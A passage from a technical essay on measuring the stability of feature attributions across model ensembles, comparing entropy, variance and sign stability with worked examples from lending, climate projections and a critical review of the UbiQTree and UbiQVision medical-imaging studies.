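Signs and top features have a limited number of outcomes, so counting members is enough to estimate their probabilities. An attribution can take any value, so its entropy requires either a density or a set of bins. Differential entropy replaces the sum with an integral over the density f:

$$h = -\int f(\phi)\ln f(\phi)\,d\phi$$

This quantity can be negative. If an attribution is spread evenly over an interval of width w, its differential entropy is ln w, which is −0.69 for a width of half a point. It falls without limit as the interval narrows, so zero does not mean certainty. It also depends on the unit. Expressing the attributions as fractions instead of percentage points divides every value by 100 and subtracts ln 100 = 4.6 from the entropy. For a normal distribution with variance s², the entropy is

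$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e s^2)$$

| Feature | Variance in squared points | Entropy, points | Entropy, fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 2.46 | −2.15 |
| Credit history | 1.6 | 1.65 | −2.95 |

The difference in entropy between the two features is the same in both units, but "entropy was a third lower" would be true only in points. Under a normal distribution, entropy depends only on the variance, so it adds no information. It can add information only when the distribution has another shape, such as two separate clusters.

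Sparse models are also a problem for density estimates, because some members may give a feature an attribution of exactly zero. The distribution of attributions then has a spike at zero, where it has no density, so the estimate depends on how much it smooths the spike. The share of zeros should therefore be reported separately, as for sign stability.

A histogram avoids the need for a density, but its entropy depends on the bins. The five attributions for income are 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12:

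| Bins | Number of members in each occupied bin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point wide | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| 5 points wide, starting at 0 | 1, 3, 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 points wide, starting at 0 | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 points wide, starting at 4 | 5 | 0 |

The same attributions can have an entropy anywhere from zero to ln 5, the maximum for five members, depending on the bin width. With many members and narrow bins, halving the bin width adds about ln 2 to the entropy.

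Software often divides the range of each feature's attributions into a fixed number of bins, which makes the entropy independent of their scale. With ten bins from the lowest value to the highest, attributions of 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12 have the same entropy as those for income, although their variance is 10,000 times smaller. Using the same bin width for every feature, in a unit that matters to the decision, avoids this.

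Even with suitable bins, a small number of members makes the estimate too low on average. Suppose an attribution is equally likely to fall into any of ten bins, so that its true entropy is ln 10 = 2.30:

| Members | Average estimated entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.26 |

A study with 100 members would therefore report a much higher entropy than one with five, although the models vary equally in both. The common Miller-Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2M), where K is the number of occupied bins, but with five members it raises the average only to about 1.66. The same bias lowers sign entropy, so five coin-flip signs have an average entropy of 0.83 bits instead of 1. For small ensembles, listing the attributions themselves is usually better.

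### When high entropy means low uncertainty

Across-feature entropy turns a row of the attribution table into shares. Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, did the same with a column, which reverses the meaning of the entropy. They trained one neural network on home equity credit applications and explained it with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare an applicant with a reference point. Lending has no standard reference point, so they tested how much the choice matters and found that changing it could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's actual profile did.

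For each applicant, they computed a feature's attribution with K reference points, divided the results by their sum, and used the resulting shares $A_j$ as probabilities:

$$H = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j \ln A_j$$

Three identical attributions of 1 become three shares of one third, which have the highest possible entropy. If only one reference point gave a nonzero attribution, the entropy would be zero. High entropy therefore means the attribution hardly depends on the reference point. Modarres and colleagues explain this reversal in an appendix.

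| Reference points | Integrated gradients: entropy | Integrated gradients: standard deviation | DeepLIFT: entropy | DeepLIFT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| On the decision boundary | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| The ten closest on the boundary | 0.192 | 0.001 | 0.230 | 0.000 |

With the ten closest reference points, entropy rose and the standard deviation was at its lowest, so a reader who took higher entropy to mean more varied attributions would be wrong. Because of the factor 1/K, the maximum entropy for ten reference points is ln 10/10 = 0.230. DeepLIFT reached this maximum, so its attributions were practically identical. Entropies are comparable only between sets of the same size, because the factor makes the maximum fall as K grows for three or more reference points.

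The two measures also conflict in the first two rows. Moving from random reference points to the decision boundary halved the standard deviation, which suggests more stable attributions, but slightly lowered the entropy, which suggests less stable ones on the reversed scale. Entropy depends on the spread relative to the mean, so it can fall even when the absolute spread shrinks.

For positive attributions that do not vary too widely, the column entropy without the factor 1/K is approximately ln K minus half the squared coefficient of variation. For income in the lender's table, with the five members in place of reference points, the approximation gives 1.53, matching the exact value to two decimals. So this version of entropy is mostly the coefficient of variation on a reversed scale. It also fails when attributions have different signs, because some shares are negative and have no logarithm.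 The five attributions for credit history add up to zero, so they cannot be turned into shares.

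## How the three measures contradict one another

Sign stability, attribution variance and across-member entropy ("entropy" from here on) all summarise one column of the attribution table, but a feature can look stable on one measure and unstable on another. Both results can be correct, because a difference between two sets of attributions can change one measure without changing another.

### What leaves each measure unchanged

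The members' attributions for income are +12, +4, +5, +8 and +6. If all five were 7 points lower, they would be +5, −3, −2, +1 and −1. Sign stability would fall from 100% to 60%, but the variance would still be 8 because the distances between members would be the same. Differential entropy would not change either, because it depends on the distribution's shape, not its position.

Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number changes the variance and differential entropy but not the signs. Under the linear formula, an applicant whose income is twice as far below the average has attributions twice as large, which quadruples the variance and adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy. If the income is the same distance above the average instead of below it, every attribution changes sign but none of the three measures changes, so a lender has to report the direction separately.

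| Change to every member's attribution | Sign stability | Variance | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant c | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiply by k > 0 | Unchanged | Multiplied by k² | Changes by ln k |
| Multiply by −1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Sign stability depends on which side of zero the attributions lie, but variance and differential entropy do not depend on where zero is. If the members' attributions form two tight clusters, moving the clusters further apart raises the variance but does not change the entropy.

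Measures that compare whole explanations can conflict for similar reasons. For example, doubling every attribution in one explanation changes its distance from the others but not the ranking of its features.

### When the attributions follow a normal distribution

Suppose a feature's attribution over the members is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. A member's attribution is then μ + sZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution. It is positive when Z is greater than −μ/s, which by symmetry has probability Φ(μ/s). If μ is negative, the most common sign is negative and has probability Φ(−μ/s). Both cases give the same formula:

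$$\text{sign stability} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|}{s}\right)$$

The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio, so the spread affects sign stability only in relation to the mean. Caraker and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for pairs of features. They divide the average gap in importance by the gap's standard deviation to work out how often the two features swap ranks.

Here are two features with attributions on the probability scale, where 0.50 means 50 percentage points:

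| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Differential entropy | −0.88 | −3.19 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sign stability | over 99.9999% | 69% |

Feature B has a hundredth of feature A's variance and a much lower entropy, so it is more stable by both measures. But its attribution has the opposite sign from the majority in 31% of the ensemble members, compared with about 3 in 10 million for feature A. A lender could safely tell an applicant that feature A raised the predicted risk, though not by exactly how much. The size of feature B's effect is known to within a point or two, but its direction is doubtful and the effect is probably too small to matter.

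The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, so attribution variance and explanation entropy can contradict each other only if the attributions are not normally distributed.

### Other distributions

The table below compares six distributions. Its entropies use bins 0.05 wide, starting at zero.

| Attributions over the members | Mean | Variance | Sign stability | Binned entropy (nats) |
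|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Half at −0.1, half at 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.01 | 98% | about 2.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0033 | 100% | 1.39 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 99 members at 0.1, one at −9.9 | 0 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.06 |

The first two distributions have the same variance and entropy because they differ only by a shift of 0.2. Yet the members all agree on the sign in one and split evenly in the other.

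The normal distribution has the same mean and variance as an ensemble with half its members at 0.1 and half at 0.3, but three times the entropy, because its values fall into many bins instead of two. Variance and entropy directly contradict each other when the members are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3. Compared with the two clusters, this even spread has a third of the variance, because many members lie near the middle, and twice the entropy, because the members occupy four bins.

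In the last case, one member out of 100 brings the mean to zero and the variance close to 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is also zero, so the normal formula gives a sign stability of 50%, even though 99 members have exactly the same attribution. Sign stability and entropy describe those 99 members well and are barely affected by the other one. A lender that looked only at the mean would conclude that the feature had no effect.

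These cases are artificial, but attributions in real ensembles can also be far from normally distributed. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) plots the SHAP values of bagged ensemble members, which are trained on bootstrap samples, for three clinical datasets. The distributions have long tails because the members rely on different predictors. On data from the Framingham heart study, one member ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors, while some others ranked them at the bottom. Most work on attribution stability, as Xiang and colleagues point out, reports averages or rankings instead of whole distributions, so readers cannot check it for such tails.

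### What one measure can guarantee about another

The contradictions have limits. A high signal-to-noise ratio guarantees a stable sign whatever the distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean, a ratio r of at least 1 implies

$$\text{sign stability} \ge \frac{r^2}{1+r^2}$$

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Sign stability if normal | Lowest possible for any distribution |
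|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.9999% | 96% |

Income in the lender's table has a ratio of 2.5, so at least 86% of the members must agree on its sign, and all of them do. A low ratio guarantees nothing about sign agreement, as the example with one extreme member shows.

Variance limits entropy in a similar way. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the highest differential entropy, so a small variance implies a low differential entropy. A large variance doesn't imply a high one, because the members may form a few tight clusters. With binned entropy, even a small variance doesn't guarantee low entropy, because the attributions may fall on both sides of a bin edge. If the edge is at 0.05, an ensemble with half its members at 0.049 and half at 0.051 has a variance of only one millionth but an entropy of 0.69, the same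 as if the halves were at −0.1 and 0.1.

Low binned entropy guarantees a stable sign only if zero is a bin edge. Each bin then contains attributions of one sign (leaving exact zeros aside), so the entropy of the signs cannot exceed the binned entropy. A binned entropy below 0.32 nats therefore means more than 90% of the members agree on the sign. If a bin extends to both sides of zero, members at −0.01 and +0.01 can share it, so the binned entropy can be zero even when the signs split evenly.

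### Negligible features and contested features

Sign stability is 50% whether the members' attributions split evenly between +0.001 and −0.001 or between +0.1 and −0.1. On the probability scale, the feature's effect is negligible in the first case. In the second, the feature adds 10 percentage points of risk in half the models and removes 10 in the other half. Distinguishing the two cases requires the sizes of the attributions as well as their signs.

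*Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework* (Makowski, Ben-Shachar and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for statistical effects. Bayesian analysis gives a distribution of values an effect might have, given the data and prior assumptions. The probability of direction is the share of this distribution with the same sign as its median, so it closely resembles sign stability. If the whole distribution lies between 0.0001 and 0.0002, the effect is almost certainly positive but too small to matter in practice. The paper therefore recommends also reporting a measure of size, such as the share of the distribution within a range of negligible values around zero.

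They compared these measures on 36,000 simulated datasets. When there was no true effect, larger samples barely changed the probability of direction but did change the share in the negligible range. A low probability of direction therefore shows uncertainty about an effect and is not evidence that the effect is absent. Likewise, a sign stability near 50% cannot show that a feature is unimportant. The comparison is imperfect because a Bayesian distribution usually narrows as data accumulate, while the distribution over ensemble members does not narrow as members are added.

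A negligible range works like a dead zone and likewise depends on the unit and the chosen width. Makowski and colleagues also note that, with a limit of 0.05, an effect of 0.0499 is negligible and one of 0.0501 is not, although the two are nearly equal.

### A joint rule from climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to summarise projections from dozens of climate models. A map of their average projection can show almost no change in a place either because all the models project little change or because they project large changes in opposite directions. The IPCC's *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, distinguishes these cases by combining size with sign:

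| Category | Models with a change larger than natural variability | Models that agree on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Robust signal | At least two-thirds | At least 80% |
| Conflicting signals | At least two-thirds | Under 80% |
| No change or no robust signal | Fewer than two-thirds | Any share |

Each model has its own threshold for natural variability, $\sqrt{2} \times 1.645\,\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in that model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 90% confidence, and √2 is there because a change is the difference between two averages.

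According to the IPCC's *AR6 WGI FGD Atlas*, the previous assessment report hatched areas on the map where the average change across all models was less than one standard deviation of natural variability. The hatching could therefore mean either consistently small changes or large opposing ones. *Communicating potentially large but non-robust changes in multi-model projections of future climate* (Zappa, Bevacqua and Shepherd, 2021) examined projections of annual rainfall and snowfall for the late 21st century under high emissions. In 19% of the hatched area and 58% of the unmarked area, the models disagreed on the direction of change but projected changes that were large on average compared with year-to-year variability.

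Zappa and colleagues avoided the cancellation by calculating a signal-to-noise ratio for each model and then taking a quadratic average, with a correction for natural variability. For attributions, the simplest equivalent is the average squared attribution, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. It can show that a feature is negligible. Every member whose attribution exceeds a threshold t in absolute value adds more than t² to the sum of squares, so

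$$\text{share of members beyond } t \le \frac{\mu^2 + s^2}{t^2}$$

With t = 0.05, at most 5% of the members can exceed the threshold for feature B. A large average square doesn't mean that many members exceed the threshold, because one extreme member can make the average large. Counting members, as the IPCC does, avoids that problem.

The IPCC rule can apply to the lender's table if the attribution replaces the projected change and the earlier dead zone of 1.5 percentage points replaces natural variability. Income and the debt ratio are then robust, and credit history has no robust signal. With a threshold of 0.5 points, all five members would exceed it for credit history but only three would agree on the sign, so credit history would have conflicting signals.

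The basis for the threshold also matters. The IPCC bases its threshold on noise, in this case natural variability, and the chapter warns that smaller changes can still have consequences if they persist for decades. For attributions, the closest equivalent is a threshold based on explainer noise, but exact SHAP values for trees need one based on what matters to the decision.

The reasons for the 80% cut-off are partly specific to climate research. The IPCC considered 90% too strict for variables such as precipitation, and avoided 66% because it would convey weak confidence. Many regional climate studies had already used 80%, partly because their ensembles were small. But chance agreement is more likely in small ensembles. If each member's sign were positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others, five members would reach at least 80% agreement 37.5% of the time, and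 twenty members would do so only 1.2% of the time.

A signal can also be robust for a group without being robust for its parts. In the IPCC's *Figure Atlas.9*, projected changes in extreme rainfall over South Asia are not robust at single grid points but are robust for the region as a whole, because local variability averages out. The same can happen with related features. For income and the debt ratio in the lender's table, the sum of their attributions varies much less than either attribution alone.

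Even with a suitable threshold, the IPCC categories can mislead when some members give a feature little or no attribution. The table below shows four examples with ten members and a threshold of 1.5 points:

| Attributions in points | IPCC category | Above +1.5 | Within 1.5 of zero | Below −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at +0.01 | No change or no robust signal | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Six at +10, four at 0 | No change or no robust signal | 60% | 40% | 0% |
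| Seven at +10, three at −0.01 | Conflicting signals | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Seven at +10, three at −10 | Conflicting signals | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The rule gives the same category to a feature that adds 10 points in most members and a feature that adds almost nothing in any member. It also treats −0.01 as a conflict with +10, because it counts the sign of every member's attribution, including those below the threshold. The last three columns separate all four cases. A feature is negligible if nearly all members fall in the middle column, and contested if a substantial share falls in each outer column. Reporting these three shares with the mean and variance would also reveal extreme members that don't show up in a count of signs.

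## A study that reports all three measures: random forests on three medical datasets

*UbiQTree*, by Dubey and colleagues, reports a standard deviation, a reading of entropy and a sign stability for the same features of the same random forests, so its results show how the three measures behave together on real data. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published a revision, with new results on the same three datasets, in the journal *Patterns* in February 2026.

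Dubey and colleagues argue that doctors usually see one exact SHAP value per feature and may base a treatment decision on it, even if a slightly different model would give another value. They want every attribution to come with an interval, and uncertain ones to go to a human expert. Computing the intervals takes little extra work with a random forest because it needs no retraining. They also argue that variance, entropy and sign stability belong together, since each describes a different aspect of the distribution of attributions. Their results support that last point well, but the method has serious problems.

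### From one forest to many sub-ensembles

The pseudocode has five steps:

1. Measure each tree's accuracy $a_k$ on its out-of-bag rows and give the tree a weight $w_k$ proportional to $e^{\beta a_k}$. The default β is 5.
2. Draw random shares π for the trees from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha w_k$. The weights add up to 1, so α, the concentration, is the total of the parameters. Its default is 0.5.
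3. Draw trees with probabilities π to form a sub-ensemble.
4. Compute SHAP values for the sub-ensemble with TreeSHAP, the exact algorithm for trees.
5. Repeat this, 500 times by default, and summarise each feature's attributions by their mean, standard deviation, 95% interval, differential entropy and sign stability.

The weights differ little between trees. A tree with 75% accuracy gets only 1.28 times the weight of a tree with 70%. A theorem in the preprint uses a different formula, in which each tree's weight is proportional to a score of its ranking ability. Typical weights under that formula would be even closer together.

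Dubey and colleagues call a sign stability of at least 90% high, one from 67% up to 90% moderate, and anything below 67% low. They also set cut-offs for the standard deviation (σ). An expert should check the attribution if σ is from 0.05 up to 0.1, and the model may need retraining if σ is 0.1 or more. The preprint misprints the range for automated decisions as "0.05 <= σ < 0.05", which no number satisfies. The intended range is presumably anything below 0.05.

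### Three datasets

These are the preprint's settings:

| | Intensive-care stays | Ovarian cancer | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 40,000 patients | 200,100 records | 4,024 patients |
| Classes | Four lengths of stay | Four levels of risk | Alive or dead |
| Trees | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Sub-ensembles | 100 | 500 | Not stated |
| Concentration α | Below 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| F1 score | 89.0% | 58.0% | 79.8% |

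The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For each class, the preprint reports the three features with the largest average absolute attributions. Here is a selection:

| Dataset and class | Feature | Standard deviation | Sign stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, no admission | Number of transfers | 0.063 | 99.0% |
| Stays, no admission | Number of clinical notes | 0.061 | 72.0% |
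| Stays, no admission | Admission procedures | 0.045 | 96.0% |
| Ovarian, no risk | Previous treatment | 0.078 | 94.6% |
| Ovarian, no risk | Smoking | 0.050 | 100% |
| Ovarian, low risk | Previous treatment | 0.063 | 71.6% |
| Ovarian, low risk | Enhancement pattern on scans | 0.020 | 86.8% |
| Breast, both classes | Age | 0.042 | 98.3% |
| Breast, both classes | Lymph nodes examined | 0.044 | 94.7% |
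| Breast, both classes | Lymph nodes with cancer | 0.037 | 92.0% |

Transfers and notes have almost the same standard deviation, but the attribution for transfers has the same sign in nearly all sub-ensembles, while the attribution for notes has the opposite sign from the majority in more than a quarter of them. If both distributions were normal, these figures would imply mean attributions of about 0.15 for transfers and 0.04 for notes. In the breast cancer data, the feature with the smallest standard deviation also has the lowest sign stability.

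The revision has sharper contrasts. The table applies the preprint's deviation cut-offs to one feature from each dataset:

| Dataset | Standard deviation | Sign stability | Verdict from the deviation | Verdict from the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 0.039 | 55% | Suitable for automated decisions | Low stability |
| Breast | 0.034 | 97% | Suitable for automated decisions | High stability |
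| Stays | 0.133 | 79.8% | Retrain the model | Moderate stability |

A hospital that checked only the deviation would accept the ovarian feature, although its sign is only slightly more consistent than chance, and reject the intensive-care feature, whose sign is much more consistent.

Stability is also a poor guide to the quality of these models. Dubey and colleagues chose the ovarian data to study a forest that fails to learn its task. Yet the twelve sign stabilities they report for it average 91%, compared with 92% for the much more accurate forest on intensive-care stays. The ovarian forest's F1 score of 58% may overstate its performance, because they created synthetic records to balance the classes before splitting the data. The test set therefore probably contains synthetic records derived from training records.

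The top-three feature lists differ between the study's preprint and its revision. In the preprint, smoking is in the top three for three of the four ovarian risk classes, with sign stabilities of 100%, 92% and 100%. In the revision, it is not in the top three for any class. Alcohol and socioeconomic status are in none of the preprint's lists but most of the revision's. The breast cancer lists changed less. Age and the number of lymph nodes examined stayed, and tumour size replaced the number of nodes with cancer. This isn't a clean test of retraining, because the settings may have changed too. But sub-ensembles of a single forest cannot reveal differences that appear only between separately trained forests.

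### What the sign-stability scores count

The scores in the preprint are consistent with counting one sign per sub-ensemble. Every score is a whole percentage with 100 sub-ensembles and a multiple of 0.2% with 500. The breast cancer scores match 295, 284 and 276 out of 300, which suggests that there were 300 sub-ensembles.

The revision includes a score of 21.2% with 20 sub-ensembles. For one patient, 20 sub-ensembles can only produce multiples of 5%, so this score probably pools attributions from many patients. It also cannot be the share of the most common sign in the usual sense, because one of two signs must always reach 50%. Treating zero as a third outcome does not help either, since the most common of three outcomes must reach a third. Several other rules could produce it:

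| Possible rule | What 21.2% would mean |
|---|---|
| Share with the more common sign, with zeros counting against both | At least 57.6% of the attributions are zero |
| Share of positive attributions | The other 78.8% are negative or zero |
| Share that match the sign of the mean | A few large attributions determine the mean's sign |
| Share of patients for whom all sub-ensembles agree | The sub-ensembles disagree for 78.8% of patients |
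| Difference between the positive and negative shares | 60.6% have one sign and 39.4% the other |

If the revision uses the same rule as the preprint, the breast cancer results exclude one of the five candidates, the share of positive attributions. In a forest with two classes, the predicted probabilities add up to 1, so a feature's attributions for death and survival are exact opposites. If age had positive attributions for survival in 98.3% of sub-ensembles, it would have positive attributions for death in at most 1.7%. The preprint gives 98.3% for both classes. The other four rules remain possible because they give identical scores for opposite attributions.

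The pseudocode defines sign stability as the probability that the sign is constant, which best fits the rule about unanimous patients but is not conclusive. Pooling would also mix variation between patients with variation between sub-ensembles, so the 55% for the ovarian feature could arise even if the sub-ensembles agree about each patient.

It is also unclear whether the standard deviations describe signed or absolute SHAP values. The preprint measures each feature's strength by its absolute SHAP values and draws a band of two standard deviations around their mean. If the deviations also describe absolute values, a feature with half its attributions at −0.1 and half at +0.1 would have a standard deviation of zero.

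### How many trees a draw contains

As α approaches zero, each Dirichlet draw puts all the weight on a single tree, choosing tree k with probability $w_k$. Since the weights $w_k$ are nearly equal, a small α mostly picks a tree at random. Favouring accurate trees would require raising β. Dubey and colleagues incorrectly describe an α below 1 as focusing on the best trees and an α above 1 as treating the trees uniformly.

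The effective number of trees in a draw is one divided by the expected sum of the squared shares. With K trees of equal weight, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha/K}$$

For α = 0.5 and 100 trees, this gives 1.5 trees. If single-tree attributions have standard deviation σ, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/(1+\alpha)$ across draws.

| α | Effective trees out of 100 | Standard deviation across draws |
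|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82σ |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.71σ |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30σ |
| 100 | 50 | 0.10σ |

Uncertainty falls as α grows, because every draw approaches the same weighted forest and the spread disappears. The preprint states the reverse, associating a small α with low uncertainty and a large α with high uncertainty.

The third step of the pseudocode, which draws trees from the shares, changes these numbers slightly. The pseudocode does not specify how many trees to draw. With α = 0.5, even 100 draws would include only about three different trees.

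A 100-tree forest grown afresh from the same data would have a standard deviation of 0.10σ, so α should be about as large as the number of trees to match it. With α at 0.5, the method measures roughly the disagreement between single trees. In the breast cancer data, the attribution for age has a standard deviation of 0.042 across sub-ensembles. If each tree counts in proportion to its share, the standard deviation is about 0.051 for single trees and would be 0.003 for 300-tree forests grown from the same data. The reported uncertainty is then 14 times too large for the full forest, whose signs would be much more stable than the reported scores suggest. The code that Dubey and colleagues deposited on Zenodo may differ from the pseudocode, which would change the size of this error.

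### Adding half the variance to the mean

The pseudocode does not use the average SHAP value of a sub-ensemble's trees as it stands. For each feature, it adds half the variance of the trees' attributions:

$$\phi_{\text{adj}} = \bar\phi + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

Dubey and colleagues call this an interaction adjustment, but it uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which contains no information about pairs of features. It can also reverse an attribution's sign, so that a feature that lowers the predicted risk appears to raise it. Suppose a feature's attribution has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across trees. The variance is 0.04, and adding half of it gives an adjusted attribution of −0.01 + 0.02 = +0.01.

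The formula also adds quantities with different units. In percentage points, the same feature has an average of −1 and a variance of 400, so its adjusted attribution is +199 points, which is more than any probability can rise. The adjustment can only raise attributions, so they also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

In a two-class forest, the adjustment would raise a feature's attributions for both survival and death, although the two should be exact opposites. The identical scores for the two breast cancer classes suggest that the reported results may not include the adjustment, but this isn't conclusive. If the trees have a standard deviation of 0.05, the adjustment would be only 0.00125 and might not change the rounded figures.

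### The variance decomposition

The central theoretical claim is that SHAP variance has an aleatoric part (irreducible noise in the data), an epistemic part (a lack of data or knowledge) and a third part, entanglement, which is supposed to capture how the first two interact. For an attribution φ, a trained model f and a training dataset D, the identity is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \underbrace{E_D[\mathrm{Var}_f(\phi \mid D)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f(E_D[\phi \mid f])}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{2C}_{\text{entanglement}}$$

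where C is the covariance between $E_D[\phi \mid f]$ and $\mathrm{Var}_f(\phi \mid D)$.

A single fixed dataset is enough to test the identity. If V is the variance across models trained on that dataset, the first term is V. Each trained model has one attribution for the patient, so the second term is also V. The covariance is zero because the variance given the dataset is a constant. The identity therefore gives 2V, twice the true variance.

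It also fails with more than one dataset. In the earlier example with two datasets and two seeds, the four attributions were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.05. The variance within each dataset is 0.01, so C is zero again, and the identity gives 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.

The proof in the preprint starts correctly with the law of total variance, but then replaces one term with the aleatoric term plus a remainder. It sets the remainder equal to C without a derivation, and in the next line C becomes 2C. Neither version can be right in general, because the units don't match. C is the covariance of an attribution and a squared attribution, so changing from fractions to percentage points multiplies it by 1,000,000 but multiplies the variances by only 10,000. C also changes sign when every attribution does, so unless C is zero, the identity would give the two breast cancer classes different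 total variances, even though their attributions are mirror images with the same spread.

The names of the first two parts are also doubtful. The aleatoric term measures how much models vary when the training data stay fixed. This variation comes from the randomness of training, and adding trees to the forest reduces it, so it isn't irreducible noise. The epistemic term is meant to measure how the attribution changes with new training data, but all the sub-ensembles come from one forest and one training set.

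The choice of α largely determines the split. If trees are weighted by their shares, the average variance within a draw is $\sigma^2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ and the variance between draws is $\sigma^2/(1+\alpha)$. These add up to σ², without any entanglement term. The "epistemic" share is therefore $1/(1+\alpha)$ for every feature in every dataset, which is 67% when α is 0.5, 50% when it is 1 and 1% when it is 100. Raising α would make uncertainty from a lack of knowledge appear to be noise in the data.

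Entanglement, meanwhile, refers to three different quantities:

| Where it appears | What it compares |
|---|---|
| The theorem | A model's mean attribution over datasets with the variance over models for a dataset |
| The pseudocode | The mean and variance of the attributions within each sub-ensemble |
| The revision's results | The importance of each feature with its standard deviation |

The first two are covariances for one feature, while the last is a correlation across features. This correlation will often be positive because a feature that the forest hardly uses has attributions near zero in every sub-ensemble, so both its importance and its spread are small. The correlation can show whether important features are also the most variable ones, but not that noise and lack of knowledge interact.

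The method also draws on Dempster-Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of values without favouring any value within it. Belief in a set counts the evidence that lies entirely inside it, and plausibility also counts evidence that only overlaps it. Dubey and colleagues measure conflict as the largest gap between the two over all possible sets. But each tree gives one exact attribution, which is either inside a set or outside it, so belief and plausibility are equal and the conflict is always 0. If the attributions are grouped into bins, the conflict is always 1, because a set containing half of every bin has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. In both cases, the conflict is the same whether or not the trees agree about a feature.

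Dubey and colleagues suggest in their abstract that reducing epistemic uncertainty requires better data and better model development. This is reasonable general advice, but they did not test it. Testing it would require comparing forests trained on better and worse data, or on more and less data.

### Entropy read from the shape of a plot

The pseudocode computes differential entropy, but for individual features the preprint describes entropy in words, based on smoothed plots of the attributions. Dubey and colleagues first define high entropy as a flat or dispersed distribution, which means low certainty about a feature's effect. They then contradict this definition by saying that, for patients who were not admitted, the number of transfers has low entropy because its distribution is uniform. A uniform distribution is completely flat and has the highest entropy of any distribution over the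 same range.

They also say that admission procedures have high entropy because their distribution is skewed. The reported standard deviations show that this comparison with transfers cannot be right. If transfers have a uniform distribution, their standard deviation of 0.063 gives a width of 0.218 and an entropy of ln 0.218 = −1.52. Admission procedures have a standard deviation of 0.045, so whatever the shape of their distribution, their entropy cannot exceed −1.68, the value for a normal distribution, and must be lower than that of transfers.

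For short stays, the preprint describes the entropy of all three top features as high and concludes that this indicates high certainty, the opposite of what its definition implies. For several ovarian features, it treats skewness as a sign of uncertainty, but skewness describes asymmetry, and a skewed distribution can be narrow or wide. The earlier example with 99 members at 0.1 and one at −9.9 is highly skewed but has a binned entropy of only 0.06 nats.

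The preprint also describes sign stability inconsistently. For previous treatment, it calls 82.8% consistency "not-very-high" in the medium-risk class but 75.4% very high in the high-risk class. The numerical cut-offs would put both in the moderate group. Reporting a binned entropy for each feature, with one bin width for the whole study, would have avoided most of these contradictions and let readers properly compare the three measures.

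### Extending the method to medical images

The same team adapted the approach to neural networks for medical images in *UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel et al., 2025). Each ensemble member is a whole network, such as a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the images come from pathology, ophthalmology and radiology. A Dirichlet distribution again supplies the weights, which now depend on how many validation images each network classified correctly.

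For each pixel, a network with weight w and attribution φ divides its evidence into three parts:

$$m_{\text{for}} = w\max(0,\tanh(\lambda\phi)),\quad m_{\text{against}} = w\max(0,-\tanh(\lambda\phi)),\quad m_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - m_{\text{for}} - m_{\text{against}}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and λ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. Dempster's rule then combines the networks by multiplying their evidence, discarding the combinations in which one network supports the diagnosis and another opposes it, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

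The result is three maps. Belief is the combined evidence for the diagnosis, plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it, and uncertainty is the gap between them. With two networks of equal weight and the paper's choice of λ = 100, a pixel's scores are as follows:

| Attributions in the two networks | Belief | Plausibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 and +0.02 | 0.732 | 1 | 0.268 |
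| +0.02 and −0.02 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.350 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

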